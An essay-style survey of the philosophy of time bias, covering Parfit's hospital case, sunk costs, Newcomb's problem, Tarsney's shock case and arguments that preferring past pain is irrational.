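# Caring about what can still be prevented and what is already settled: is the difference rational?

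## Two contrasts: past and future, settled and preventable

Most people mind a pain that is still to come more than an equal pain that is over. Many also feel that a harm they can no longer prevent deserves less concern than one they can still prevent. These attitudes are *time-asymmetric*, meaning that they depend on whether an outcome is past or future, or settled or open, even when everything else about it is the same. Philosophers disagree about whether such attitudes are rational. David Hume wrote about the difference between past and future in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), and Arthur Prior took it up again in 1959. *Bias Towards the Future*, an overview of the debate, points out that sustained work on the question is recent. Experiments on how people actually feel are also recent.

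Much of the modern discussion starts from a case invented by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Rationality and Time*, a paper for a 1983 meeting of the Aristotelian Society in London, he imagines waking up in hospital, where he has come for an operation that is completely safe and always works. Patients cannot have an anaesthetic because they have to cooperate with the surgeon, and Parfit remembers from a previous operation how much it hurts. The hospital now gives patients a drug afterwards that wipes out their memory of the last few hours. Parfit cannot remember going to sleep, and he asks the nurse whether his operation is still to come. She knows he is one of two patients but has forgotten which, so she goes to check. One patient had the longest operation ever performed yesterday, with ten hours of pain, and the other will have a short operation later today, with one hour of pain.

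Parfit hopes that he is the patient who suffered for ten hours, and he expects most people to share the hope, although it is a hope for a life with nine more hours of agony in it. (In later experiments most adults did share it, as Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, so long as the pain left no memory behind.)

The amnesia makes the comparison fair. A patient facing pain later today believes it will happen and can imagine to some extent how bad it will be, but he has nothing like a memory of it. If he could remember yesterday's pain, the past case would include something the future case lacks. The effect of that memory would also be unpredictable, since some memories of pain are themselves painful and others are not. Without the memory, his two possible states of mind differ only in whether the pain is past or future and in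 how many hours of pain there are.

The drug makes the patient forget the pain, but Parfit argues that pain can matter even if the patient will not remember it. Someone who knows he is about to die still has reason for concern on learning that the death will be painful. In another version of the case, without the drug, the patient remembers a long stretch of pain yesterday but not how long it lasted. Either it lasted five hours and the operation is finished, or it lasted two hours and there is another hour to come later today. Parfit would still prefer that it had lasted five hours, even though that means five hours of pain in total instead of three.

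### Past harms and settled harms

Ten hours of pain yesterday are past, and nobody can do anything about them now. These are two different facts. An outcome is *settled* if nothing the agent can now do will change it, and *preventable* if its occurrence still depends on what the agent does. In ordinary life everything past is settled, and much of what people worry about in the future is preventable, so the two contrasts mostly coincide and are easy to confuse. They are still separate, and combining them gives four cases.

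| | Preventable | Settled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future | A tooth will start to ache next month unless its owner sees a dentist this week. | A prisoner's captors will torture him later today, and nothing he can do will stop them. |
| Past | A man can reduce the number of electric shocks he received last week (possible only in imagined cases). | Parfit had three days of severe pain in 1979, the worst he could remember. |

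The prisoner is also Parfit's example. The man with the shocks comes from *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski 2025), a short book surveying the field. In that example, a demon with a time machine makes the past depend on a present choice.

Someone who cares less about harms only because they are settled would, in the prisoner's place, stop dreading the torture as soon as he was certain that he could not escape it, and its being over would make no further difference to him. Someone who cares less about harms only because they are past would dread the torture until it ended and then feel relief. The cases of the prisoner and the man with the shocks distinguish these two people, but the toothache and the pain of 1979 do not, since both people would worry about the tooth and care little about the pain of 1979. Parfit expected real prisoners to go on dreading what they could not stop.

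Whether an outcome is settled also depends on who could prevent it and when. The torture is settled for the prisoner, but the guard can still prevent it. The toothache is preventable this week but may be settled by next week, well before anything hurts.

A settled fact may still be unknown. In the hospital example, it is already settled which patient Parfit is, and the nurse's errand will change only what he knows. In another of his examples, he learns that an old friend, from whom he parted in anger, is dying in a distant country. He cannot telephone her, so he sends an express letter asking her to forgive him. A week later, he does not know whether she is alive or whether the letter has arrived. If he can do nothing more, the outcome is settled for him, but he cannot say whether it is in the past or the future. He wants her to get the letter before she dies, and as long as the events happen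 in that order, he does not care whether they are past or future.

Someone can also be certain of something that is not yet settled. A woman may be quite sure that she will keep an appointment tomorrow, though whether she keeps it still depends on her.

### Three kinds of attitude and three ways to assess them

Caring less about a past pain might mean ranking it as less bad, feeling less about it, or doing less to avoid it. The first is a preference, the second is an emotion, such as dread or relief, and the third is a disposition to choose one option over another when both are available.

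Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, warns against treating preferences as merely dispositions to choose. He prefers that the First World War had not happened, though no choice of his could affect whether it did. Preferences about the past show up in feelings, as when the patient's relief at the nurse's news reveals which answer he preferred. Parfit adds that people can want things that nobody could have brought about. The Pythagoreans, for example, wanted the square root of two to be a rational number (a ratio of whole numbers), which is logically impossible.

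People's emotions can also differ from their preferences. Someone may prefer that the war had never happened without being upset about it now, and a patient may dread an injection that he prefers and chooses to have. Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, distinguishes two senses of "preference". In one sense, an observer ascribes preferences to people based on their behaviour. In the other, a preference is a conscious mental state linked to beliefs and desires. Phillips argues that anyone who calls the hospital preference rational or irrational must mean the mental state.

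An attitude is *fitting* when its object merits it. Howard and Rowland, in *Fittingness*, give the example of fear, which is fitting when its object is fearsome. Fit depends on an attitude's strength as well as its kind. A wasp may merit some fear, but a person can still fear it far too much. The dispute about past pain is largely about how much concern, if any, ten hours of agony still merit once they are over.

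An attitude is *useful* when having it does some good, and a useful attitude need not be fitting. Howard and Rowland repeat a well-known example in which a demon threatens to kill you unless you value a saucer of mud. Valuing the mud would save your life, but the mud does not deserve to be valued. A fitting attitude can also do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* gives the example that people who desire happiness may be less likely to get it, which would make the desire harmful but happiness no less desirable. Similarly, someone who has lost the person he loved most should perhaps try, after a time, to grieve less, because grief makes him unhappy, but according to Parfit, he still had a reason to grieve.

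*Rational* is harder to define. Podgorski counts people as irrational when they make some kind of mistake, and deliberately says no more than that, because philosophers disagree about what rationality is. Some think it is coherence among a person's attitudes, and others think it is responding properly to reasons. Many also tie it to what a person reasonably believes, so that it can be rational to drink poison if you reasonably take it for water. The drinker's calm is then rational, but it is unfitting, because the poison merits fear, and it does him no good. So if someone shows that caring less about the past helps people get on with their lives, they have shown that the attitude is useful, but whether it is fitting or rational needs a separate argument.

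### Future bias, near bias and uncertainty

*Future bias* is the preference, other things equal, for pains to be in the past and pleasures in the future. Most discussion of it concerns a person's own *hedonic* goods and harms, meaning pleasures and pains as the person experiences them. Parfit thinks the bias does not apply to events that bring pride or shame, and he sets these aside.

At its weakest, the bias only breaks ties between equal pains. At its strongest, it gives past pain no weight, so that any amount of pain yesterday is better than the slightest pain tomorrow. Dougherty's imagined character Victoria falls in between. For her, five hours of past pain are exactly as bad as one hour of future pain. In Parfit's hospital case, she would count the ten hours of pain yesterday as equivalent to two hours still to come, so she would hope to be the patient with one hour ahead. To share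 Parfit's hope of being the patient with ten hours behind him, a person must count an hour of past pain as less than a tenth as bad as an hour of future pain. In Dougherty's version, the choice is between four hours yesterday and one hour tomorrow, so Victoria would hope for the past operation.

*Near bias* is the preference, other things equal, that pleasures come sooner and pains later. Parfit imagines a man with this bias, Proximus, who might choose ten hours of pain next year over one hour later today. Proximus chooses between two future times, whereas the hospital patient compares a future time with a past one.

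In practice the two biases can mask each other's effects. People who get a painful treatment over with early, or save the best part of a meal for last, seem to have no near bias. Parfit suggests that they may have one, but that their future bias outweighs it because they want the pain behind them and the pleasure still ahead. He remembered deciding at his tenth birthday, while eating his cake, to save the marzipan for last from then on.

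*Temporal neutrality* is the view that the timing of a good or harm is not in itself a reason to care more or less about it. Dougherty notes that a neutralist can still care about the order of events, and might think it better to begin life in disgrace and gain honour later than to live the same events in reverse. But under neutrality, how much any part of that life matters should not depend on the point the person has reached in it.

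Near bias is discounting an event because it is further in the future, even when it is just as likely to happen. Discounting for uncertainty is different and uncontroversial. Podgorski compares a dinner now at a favourite restaurant with a voucher for the same dinner in a year. The voucher is worth less because by then the restaurant may have shut or the diner's tastes may have changed. Parfit's rule for judging what is in someone's interests is to "discount for uncertainty, but not for mere remoteness".

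Future bias, too, has to be a response to time itself. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?*, a paper on future bias and attitudes to risk, does not count someone as future-biased if they want pleasures to lie ahead only because they enjoy looking forward to them. Such a person wants more enjoyment and would be content with any arrangement that provided it. None of these definitions mentions control, so a person can be future-biased about pains that were never preventable.

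### The main positions

Some philosophers hold that rationality requires future bias, so a patient who did not mind whether his operation was behind or ahead of him would be making a mistake. Others hold that rationality permits future bias but does not require it, so people may prefer their pains to be past or have no such preference. Temporal neutralists, including David Brink, Meghan Sullivan and Dougherty, hold that rationality forbids it. They think mere location in time is "not normatively relevant", as *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?* puts it. Phillips holds that future-biased preferences cannot be assessed as rational or irrational.

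*The rationality of near bias toward both future and past events* (2021) describes what it calls the traditional hybrid view, on which rationality forbids near bias and either permits or requires future bias. Neutralists reply that anyone who rejects near bias should reject future bias too.

The same four answers are possible for the contrast between settled and preventable harms, and a person can answer the two questions differently. A philosopher could hold that being unable to prevent a harm justifies caring less about it, and that its being over gives no further reason to care less. On that view, the prisoner who is certain he will be tortured has as much reason to be calm beforehand as he will have afterwards.

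## Can a settled outcome bear on a choice?

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle remarks that no one chooses to have sacked Troy, because people deliberate about future events that could turn out either way, and the past can no longer turn out differently. He agrees with the poet Agathon that even a god lacks one power, which is to undo the past. Hume also thought that the past never determines what people choose, and he found this unsurprising because nothing anyone does can alter it. He treated the past's weaker effect on the passions as a separate puzzle, as *Future bias in action* points out.

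Aristotle's reason applies to settled outcomes in general. The prisoner who cannot escape this afternoon's torture has no reason to deliberate about whether it will happen, even though it is in the future. But something that nobody can choose may still affect which of the remaining options is best. Someone who wants to cross a river cannot choose its depth, but the depth makes a big difference to where she should cross.

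### Sunk costs

Suppose a family has spent £80,000 restoring an old boat. Finishing will cost another £30,000, the finished boat will be worth £50,000 to them, and an unfinished boat is worth nothing. If they finish, they end up at −80,000 − 30,000 + 50,000 = −£60,000. If they stop, they end up at −£80,000, so finishing is better by £20,000. If they had spent some other amount S, the difference would be (−S − 30,000 + 50,000) − (−S). S cancels, so finishing is better by £20,000 however much they have already spent.

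Economists call the 80 a *sunk cost* and consider it a fallacy to treat it as a reason to go on. If the remaining work cost 60, the family should stop, however much they had already spent. But at the estimated 30, it would be a mistake to give up because the project as a whole loses them 60. That loss is a reason to wish they had never started, but finishing is still better than stopping now. Past spending can also be useful evidence. If the family originally expected the whole job to cost 60, they have reason to doubt the new estimate of 30.

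A tendency to honour sunk costs can be useful. The Prindle Institute (2022) describes buying a concert ticket on Friday to make it more likely that you will go on Saturday, as you think you should. If you know that having already paid tends to get you out of the house, buying the ticket will help, and it may also convince a doubtful friend that you are coming. But the usefulness of the tendency does not show that the price of the ticket is a reason to go on Saturday.

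The 80 cancelled because the family's total was the sum of what had happened and what was still to come. Values do not always add like this. Suppose that each hour of pain is worse the more pain a person has already had, so that a life with T hours of pain is bad to degree T². After P hours, one more adds (P + 1)² − P² = 2P + 1. The next hour therefore adds 5 if she has already had two hours of pain, and 21 if she has had ten. If she could avoid that hour by accepting some other harm that adds 10, she should endure the hour in the first case and accept the other harm in the second, even though the hour would feel the same in both.

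A fourth drink does more damage than a first only because the earlier drinks have changed the body. That difference lies in what is still to come, so the ordinary sunk-cost rule covers it. Under the squared formula, the earlier hours change how bad the next one is, even though it would go the same way and feel the same. People often reason this way about fairness. If one of two equally rested nurses has worked the last five Christmas shifts, most people would give the next one to the other nurse.

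Someone who thinks about pain like this lets her past suffering affect her choices without thinking she can change it. A temporal neutralist could accept the squared formula or simply add up the hours, since neutrality concerns when pain happens, not how amounts of it combine. A person who gives past pain no weight at all would give up just as much to avoid the next hour in both cases.

### Facts that are settled but unknown

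Yesterday somebody tossed a fair coin and hid the result. A bookmaker now sells a ticket that pays £10 if the coin landed heads. The outcome is settled, but a buyer who does not know it should value the ticket at about £5, just as she would if the toss were tomorrow. Her winnings depend both on how the coin landed, which she cannot change, and on whether she buys the ticket, which she can still decide.

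In a passage that *The Practical Arrow* quotes, the physicist Roger Penrose argues that people's ignorance of the future is not the only reason it seems open. People feel that they can affect the future, however hard it is to predict, and that they cannot change even the parts of the past they know little about. The buyer, for example, does not try to make yesterday's coin land heads, even though she may not know how it landed.

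In a 1964 article on bringing about the past, Michael Dummett described a case in which trying to do so seems natural. A father hears on the radio that his son's ship sank a few hours ago and that there were few survivors. He prays for his son to have been among them. Some religious thinkers consider such a prayer improper because they think it asks God to make what happened not have happened, which is impossible. Dummett replies that the father is not asking for that, since God could have known hours ago that the father would pray now, and could have saved the son for that reason.

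A critic might say that the prayer is pointless because either the son drowned, and it is futile, or he survived, and it is unnecessary. Dummett points out that the same reasoning would keep people out of air-raid shelters, since either a bomb is going to kill you or it is not. That argument fails because whether the bomb kills you may depend on whether you take shelter. So the critic has to show independently that the son's fate does not depend on the prayer. But the prayer makes sense only while the father does not know whether his son survived. Dummett thought that nobody can coherently hold three beliefs together: that an act is in his power, that it helps to bring about some earlier event, and that he could find out before acting whether the event had occurred, whatever he intended to do.

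### Acting for the sake of the past

Many ordinary reasons for acting come from past events that the act cannot change. Someone who promised last month to help a friend move house has a reason to turn up on Saturday, and someone whose neighbour nursed her through an illness has a reason to do something for the neighbour. Both are choosing future acts, so Aristotle is still right about the objects of choice. But the promise and the neighbour's care explain why those acts are worth choosing. Trust and reputation account for part of this, though most people think a promise still counts after the person it was made to has died, even if nobody else knows about it.

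Thomas Kelly extends the idea to sacrifices in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). The value of an action depends partly on what happens afterwards, so a later action can sometimes redeem an earlier one. *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes his example of a person who prefers that other people's great sacrifices for something valuable not be in vain. Suppose two wetlands would cost the same to save, but volunteers gave years of their lives to one and nobody has done anything for the other. On Kelly's reasoning, it can be rational to choose the first, because saving it would mean that the volunteers had succeeded. The Prindle Institute describes this as changing the meaning of past events, which does not require causally affecting them.

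Kelly's point is compatible with the arithmetic of the boat. If the restoration was a dead father's project, his children might value the finished boat at 60 instead of 50. The 80 still cancels, and the father's effort counts by making completion worth more. Similarly, *Sunk Costs* (2004), a post on the philosophy blog Crooked Timber, comments that Kelly is less concerned to defend honouring sunk costs than to defend actions that people usually describe that way. The post's example of the fallacy is the Boston Red Sox baseball team, which kept playing Tony Clark long after he had shown that he would not justify his $5 million salary. More poor games could not make the salary money well spent. Kelly's reason applies only where carrying on would complete the earlier effort, and it can be outweighed. A government that fights on so that its dead soldiers will not have died in vain has to consider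 the soldiers who will die next. If it cannot win the war, Kelly's reason does not apply.

### Separability and resolute choice

In its strictest form, *separability* is the principle that a person's preferences about the future should not depend on the past. The squared formula for pain violates it, and so does gratitude. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends a weaker principle, which treats a decision as a tree that branches at each choice and each chance event, with a complete outcome at the end of every branch. On this principle, whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. The outcomes can include anything she cares about, so a promise or a past pain may still count.

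This principle matters for arguments about exploitation. The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives the standard example in the 80,000 Hours interview *Christian Tarsney on future bias and a possible solution to moral fanaticism*. Someone prefers an apple to an orange, an orange to a banana, and a banana to an apple. She starts with an apple and pays a cent to exchange it for a banana, another cent to exchange the banana for an orange, and a third to exchange the orange for an apple. She now has an apple again and three cents less. Philosophers call this series of trades a *money pump*, and many of them take vulnerability to it as a sign that her preferences are irrational.

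Edward McClennen proposed escaping this by being a *resolute* chooser, who picks the plan that looks best at the outset, which here is to refuse every trade, and follows it even when she would otherwise prefer to do something else. Resolute choosers can do better by their own standards. Parfit imagined a man stranded in a desert, whom a driver will take to town only if he is going to pay her when they arrive. He is bad at lying, so she can tell whether he will. Once he reaches town, his rescue is settled and paying gains him nothing. If he chooses only by what lies ahead, he will not pay, and the driver will realise this and leave him in the desert. If he is resolute, he survives because she can tell that he will pay.

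Gustafsson objects that the reason for adopting a plan may no longer hold by the time the agent has to carry it out. In the desert, the agent will die without the plan, but once he is in town, he can abandon it and still be alive, with his money. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to act against what one prefers, all things considered, at the moment of choice, and that having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it. If the woman with the fruit refuses the last trade because she could have kept her first apple for nothing, he would reply that the free apple is now a sunk cost.

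A resolute chooser might say that she cares about sticking to her plans, so "an orange, having kept to my plan" is a better outcome for her than an apple. Gustafsson rejects this reply because he thinks it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake. He accepts that this is a substantive restriction on what people may prefer. An example from the economist Mark Machina makes it hard to say which preferences the restriction should rule out. A mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss, but Benjamin reminds his mother of this preference and asks her to toss again. She tells him that he has had his chance.

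Benjamin can no longer win the toss, yet his mother seems right to take into account that he could have. Gustafsson could describe the outcome as "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss", so that everything relevant to the mother's choice still lies ahead. But then the resolute chooser can ask why the description of an outcome may include fairness but not loyalty to a plan. The disagreement is about which features of the past are worth caring about, and we can't work that out from the structure of the decision tree.

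Another objection, from the online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, is that separability amounts to assuming that agents have no memory. This goes too far, because an agent who respects the principle can remember everything and use her memories to predict what will happen next. But she cannot treat the fact that she once had a better option as a reason to turn down the best one she has left.

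### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle that is a harder test for the sunk-cost rule. A very reliable predictor of human choices puts two boxes in front of you, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. The predictor has already acted on the prediction when you choose. The contents of the opaque box are therefore settled but unknown, like yesterday's coin, except that your choice is evidence about them.

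*Evidential decision theorists* judge an option by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that you choose it. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking the opaque box alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. They recommend taking only the opaque box, and would do so as long as the predictor was right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

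*Causal decision theorists* judge an option by what it brings about. The money is either there or not. If q is your probability that it is there, one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The unknown contents cancel in the same way as the 80 spent on the boat, and taking both boxes wins by $1,000 whatever q is. Dmitri Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, states the theory in a form that makes this step visible. The value of an act A has three ingredients: how probable you think each possible world is, what would happen in that world if you did A, and how desirable the result would be. In symbols,

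V(A) = Σᵢ Σⱼ C(wᵢ) × would(A, wᵢ, wⱼ) × D(wⱼ).

A causal theorist uses the same probabilities C(wᵢ) for every act, so taking one box cannot make it more probable that the money is there. An evidential theorist uses the probability of each world given the act A, which changes with the act. Causal theorists therefore extend the sunk-cost rule to everything their choice does not affect, while evidential theorists apply it only where their choice also gives no evidence about what is settled.

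Each theory has awkward consequences. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that an inherited condition both makes people want to smoke and kills many of them young. Smoking would then be evidence that you have the condition, so evidential decision theory seems to advise against it, even though abstaining would not cure you. Most people think this advice is wrong. Evidential theorists can answer that you already know you want to smoke, so lighting a cigarette gives you no new evidence about the condition. *Newcomb University*, a humorous dialogue by Adam Elga, presents the same problem. In it, a Professor Evidentia prepares to fire a stun gun at a visitor to reduce the number of shocks the visitor can expect. The visitor assumes that this shock would prevent a worse one later, but it would only be a sign of which programme of shocks is already in place.

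Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that Newcomb's problem supports the causal side but that examples by Arif Ahmed support the evidential side. In one of Ahmed's examples, the laws of nature and the distant past determine everything you do, and you must take one of two bets on the proposition that the past was such as to make you take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Causal theorists hold the settled past fixed, so they favor Bet 1, which pays $9 more than Bet 2 whatever the past was like. But if you take Bet 1, the proposition is false and you are certain to lose $1, while if you take Bet 2, it is true and you are certain to win $1.

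Kment's own proposal keeps part of the causal idea. An agent judges an option by considering the possible worlds in which she takes it and in which every fact that her decision does not causally affect is as it actually is.

### Tarsney's case

Philosophers long assumed that a preference for pain to be past could never affect what anyone does. *Preferring Pains to be Past* (2007), a blog post responding to Parfit, argued that no actually possible choice could reveal such a preference, because that would require something like time travel or a God who acts on foreknowledge. Tarsney's *Thank goodness that's Newcomb* (2017) turned this kind of idea into an argument about rational action.

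In Podgorski's version, a demon has abducted Tim and given him thousands of equally unpleasant electric shocks over several days, so many that Tim has lost count. Before letting him go, the demon offers him the choice of pressing a button and receiving one more shock or leaving without pressing it. The demon chose the number of earlier shocks by following instructions that a minion brought back in a time machine, and he is now about to send the minion off with those instructions. They will be to shock Tim 10,000 times if he presses the button and 10,005 times if he does not.

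Pressing the button gives Tim 10,001 shocks in total, and refusing gives him 10,005. He should press it if he counts past and future shocks equally, but refuse if past shocks count for less than a fifth as much as future ones. If they count for exactly a fifth, as they would for Dougherty's Victoria, he should be indifferent. There is only one history, so the time machine does not let Tim erase shocks he has had, but his choice now helps to explain what that history already contains. The five extra shocks are therefore past but preventable, like those of the man with the demon's time machine in the earlier table.

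Tarsney also has a version without time travel, in which the torturer predicts whether the victim will accept a final shock. The victim receives fewer shocks during the week if the torturer expects him to accept it, and more if the torturer expects him to refuse. When the victim chooses, the earlier shocks are past and settled, and his choice is only evidence about how many there were. What he should do depends on both his attitude to time and his decision theory.

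| | Shocks depend on a time traveller | Shocks depend on a prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral about time, causal decision theorist | Takes the shock | Refuses |
| Neutral about time, evidential decision theorist | Takes the shock | Takes the shock |
| Strongly future-biased, either theory | Refuses | Refuses |

Refusing in the predictor's version is therefore weak evidence of future bias, because a causal theorist who is neutral about time would also refuse. He would do so because the past shocks are settled, not because they are past. Only the time-travel version distinguishes these two reasons for everyone, and some philosophers distrust decision theory in time-travel cases. Huw Price and Nikk Effingham have argued that it is rational to choose as an evidential theorist would in certain cases with time travel and foreknowledge. Bourne and Caddick Bourne dispute this in *The Absurdity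 of Rational Choice*.

Tarsney finds it reasonable for Tim to refuse. He concludes that caring more about future pain than past pain can affect which actions are rational, as well as which feelings are. This, he argues, makes the attitude hard to defend as a useful rule of thumb that people follow because they cannot affect the past. If that were the whole explanation, their concern about past shocks should return once they could affect them, and Tarsney's own intuition was that it barely does. The other standard defence of future bias appeals to the passage of time. If only that defence remains, people who accept the *B-theory*, on which time does not really pass, may have to revise their attitudes to past and future experience considerably.

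Not everyone shares the intuition. *Future bias in action* reports that Dale Dorsey expects few people would accept a less painful operation today to undo a ten-hour one yesterday, while Antti Kauppinen thinks it irrational to let future bias influence a choice. Tarsney told 80,000 Hours that a survey he later ran on a version of the case had undercut his view. Podgorski uses the case to argue that future-biased people can be exploited.

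### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov proposed a puzzle in 2009 in which the agent knows the settled facts, unlike in Newcomb's problem and Tarsney's case. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin, tells you that it came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if you were the sort of person who would pay $100 on tails. You knew nothing about the arrangement before the toss, and you will never meet the predictor again.

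Causal decision theorists refuse to pay because paying brings about nothing good. Evidential decision theorists take one box in Newcomb's problem, but they also refuse here, because the coin has already landed tails and paying would not be evidence of any gain. The man in the desert is rescued because he is someone who pays, whereas the person who pays here gets nothing in return.

An *updateless* agent pays. She chooses a single policy covering every situation she might face, using the probabilities she had before learning which one she is in, and follows it. Before the toss, paying on tails was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and refusing was worth nothing. She therefore gives weight to the $10,000 even though she knows she has not received it and never will.

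*On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay on Gustafsson's work, argues that updatelessness undermines separability because the updateless agent's choice depends on the heads branch, which she can no longer reach. A defender of separability can grant that signing a binding contract before the toss would have been wise, yet deny that this is a reason to hand over $100 now. The updateless agent replies that someone who reasons this way would have received nothing if the coin had landed heads.

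That answer also raises the question of how far back she should go. Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. Before anyone calculates the digit, she thinks it is equally likely to be odd or even. If it turns out to be even, it could never have been odd, so a policy of paying would require her to give up $100 for a possibility that never existed.

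## Arguments that preferring past pain is irrational

Parfit's patient hopes that he has already suffered for ten hours rather than that he will suffer for one hour later. If someone chose ten hours of pain over one and got nothing in return, most people would think he had made a mistake. Temporal neutralists think the patient's hope is a mistake too. Latham, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, distinguish two kinds of objection to such preferences. One is that they respond to something that does not matter (an arbitrariness argument), and the other is that they can leave people worse off (an upshot argument).

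### Is being past an arbitrary difference?

Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls objected to near bias because one time's being closer than another is no reason to care more about how one fares then. As *Bias Towards the Future* explains, the same objection seems to apply to future bias. Podgorski sets it out in steps:

1. A rational person's preferences do not respond to arbitrary differences, meaning differences that give no reason to prefer one thing to another.
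2. Whether an experience is past or future is an arbitrary difference.
3. A future-biased person's preferences respond to that difference.
4. So future bias is irrational.

The general idea is attractive in Podgorski's example of Garfield, who hates having pain on Mondays, although it feels the same as on any other day. He would rather have an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday than with anaesthetic next Monday. If he learns that he hurt himself badly one Tuesday in a childhood accident he no longer remembers, he is glad that it was not a Monday. This seems irrational, and the obvious explanation is that he has no reason to mind a pain more because it falls on a Monday. Neutralists think that we likewise have no reason to mind a pain less because it is in the past.

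People who prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla like the taste of chocolate more, which gives them a reason to choose it, so they are not a counterexample. Garfield does not find pain on Monday any worse than pain on other days, so he has no similar reason for his preference.

A follower of Hume would say that preferences do not need reasons. Hume held that someone who would let the whole world be destroyed to avoid a scratched finger is not unreasonable, so long as this preference does not rest on a false belief. A Humean can still criticise the woman who paid to trade fruit in a circle, because her preferences conflict with one another. But the patient's hope that his operation is over need not conflict with anything else he wants at that moment. The problem with this reply is that, by the same reasoning, Garfield is not irrational either. Parfit thought that preferences like Garfield's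 were so clearly irrational that we should reject any theory that allows them.

Some philosophers give a less sweeping reply, that a preference may rest on neutral grounds, which are considerations that count neither for nor against it, just as morality permits an act that nobody has any reason to object to. Others think that wanting something can itself create a reason. If it is good for people to get what they want, Garfield's life goes better when his pain falls on a Tuesday, as he wants, so he has a reason to prefer that. But these replies show at most that future bias is rationally permissible. To show that it is rationally required, someone would have to explain why everyone has a reason to care less about a pain because it is over.

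A related argument appeals to self-interest. Ten hours of pain are worse for the patient than one, so he seems to be hoping for a worse life. But rationality does not require people to want only what is best for themselves. If it did, giving up a holiday to look after a friend would be irrational. If rationality requires only some concern for one's own good, the patient can have that concern and also care about when his pain happens. Podgorski points out that the neutralist must then show that caring about the timing is arbitrary, so the appeal to self-interest adds nothing.

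Brink and Dougherty have also looked for arbitrary limits to the bias. People seemed to have it about their own pain but not about that of distant strangers, and about pain but not about disgrace. A preference with such limits looks like a quirk of psychology rather than a response to reasons. However, Latham and colleagues report that recent experiments found neither difference, although they did find a stronger bias about bad events than about good ones. Even if the bias is uneven, it doesn't follow that people should give it up, because they could extend it instead. Caspar Hare, whom Dougherty cites, recommends extending the bias to our concern about other people.

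### A pain pump for people who dislike risk

A Humean who accepts Garfield's preference may still object to preferences that conflict over time. Podgorski imagines a patient, Dolores, who has an equal chance of a two-hour operation on Monday or a one-hour operation on Wednesday. The Monday operation would leave her with temporary amnesia. On Sunday she hopes for the short operation, but on Tuesday, unable to remember whether she has had the long one, she hopes that she has.

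Someone who prefers her pain to be in the past can't do anything to put it there. But *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (Dougherty 2011) shows that this preference can make her exploitable if she is also risk-averse, meaning that she is liable to accept a series of choices that leaves her worse off by her own standards at every time.

A lottery ticket with an equal chance of paying $20 or nothing is worth $10 on average. A risk-averse person might exchange it for a ticket with an equal chance of paying $10.90 or $8.90, losing ten cents on average but avoiding the risk of getting nothing. Dougherty's argument concerns people who will always accept some reduction in the average result, however small, to narrow the gap between the better and worse results of such a gamble.

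Dolores will have an operation on either Monday or Wednesday, but she doesn't know which. Before Monday, a doctor offers her an unpleasant-tasting pill that will shorten the operation by ten minutes if it is on Monday, but lengthen it by ten minutes if it is on Wednesday. The Monday operation would be worse because it would last two hours, so she takes the pill despite its taste. On Tuesday, she still doesn't know whether she has had the operation, and the doctor offers her another pill. This one will shorten a Wednesday operation by ten minutes, but if she had the operation on Monday, it will give her ten minutes of equal pain on Wednesday. The worse possibility now is that the operation is still to come, so she takes this pill too.

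| | If the operation is on Monday | If the operation is on Wednesday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pain without pills | 120 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Effect of the first pill | −10 minutes | +10 minutes |
| Effect of the second pill | +10 minutes | −10 minutes |
| Pain with both pills | 120 minutes | 60 minutes |

Dolores has taken two unpleasant pills and gained nothing. A temporally neutral patient would have refused Tuesday's pill because she would still consider the long operation the worse possibility, and the pill would add to its pain. Dolores would make the same choices even if she gave past pain some weight. If she gave it a fifth of the weight of future pain, as Victoria does, the Monday operation, now 110 minutes long, would count as 22 minutes on Tuesday, compared with 70 minutes for an operation still to come.

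In this version, the pills also move ten minutes of pain from Monday to Wednesday if she has the early operation. Dougherty's original version avoids this complication because the patient has some surgery on Thursday under either course of treatment. There, both pills change only Thursday's pain, and taking both adds exactly one minute of pain in either case.

Dolores might foresee this and decide to refuse both pills. But she decides about one pill at a time, and each time she prefers to take the pill she is offered, whether or not she takes the other. She always prefers taking neither to taking both, but she never gets to make that choice. Dougherty notes that this is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two people each do what is best for themselves, whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here, the two people are Dolores on Sunday and Dolores on Tuesday.

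A resolute chooser could plan to refuse both pills and stick to the plan. But the woman trading fruit could protect herself in the same way, so anyone who relies on resolution here has to give up the usual argument against circular preferences.

The argument against future bias is then:

1. Someone who is both future-biased and risk-averse is exploitable.
2. It is irrational to have a combination of preferences that makes one exploitable.
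3. If a combination of preferences is irrational, at least one of those preferences is irrational by itself.
4. Risk aversion is not irrational.
5. So future bias is irrational.

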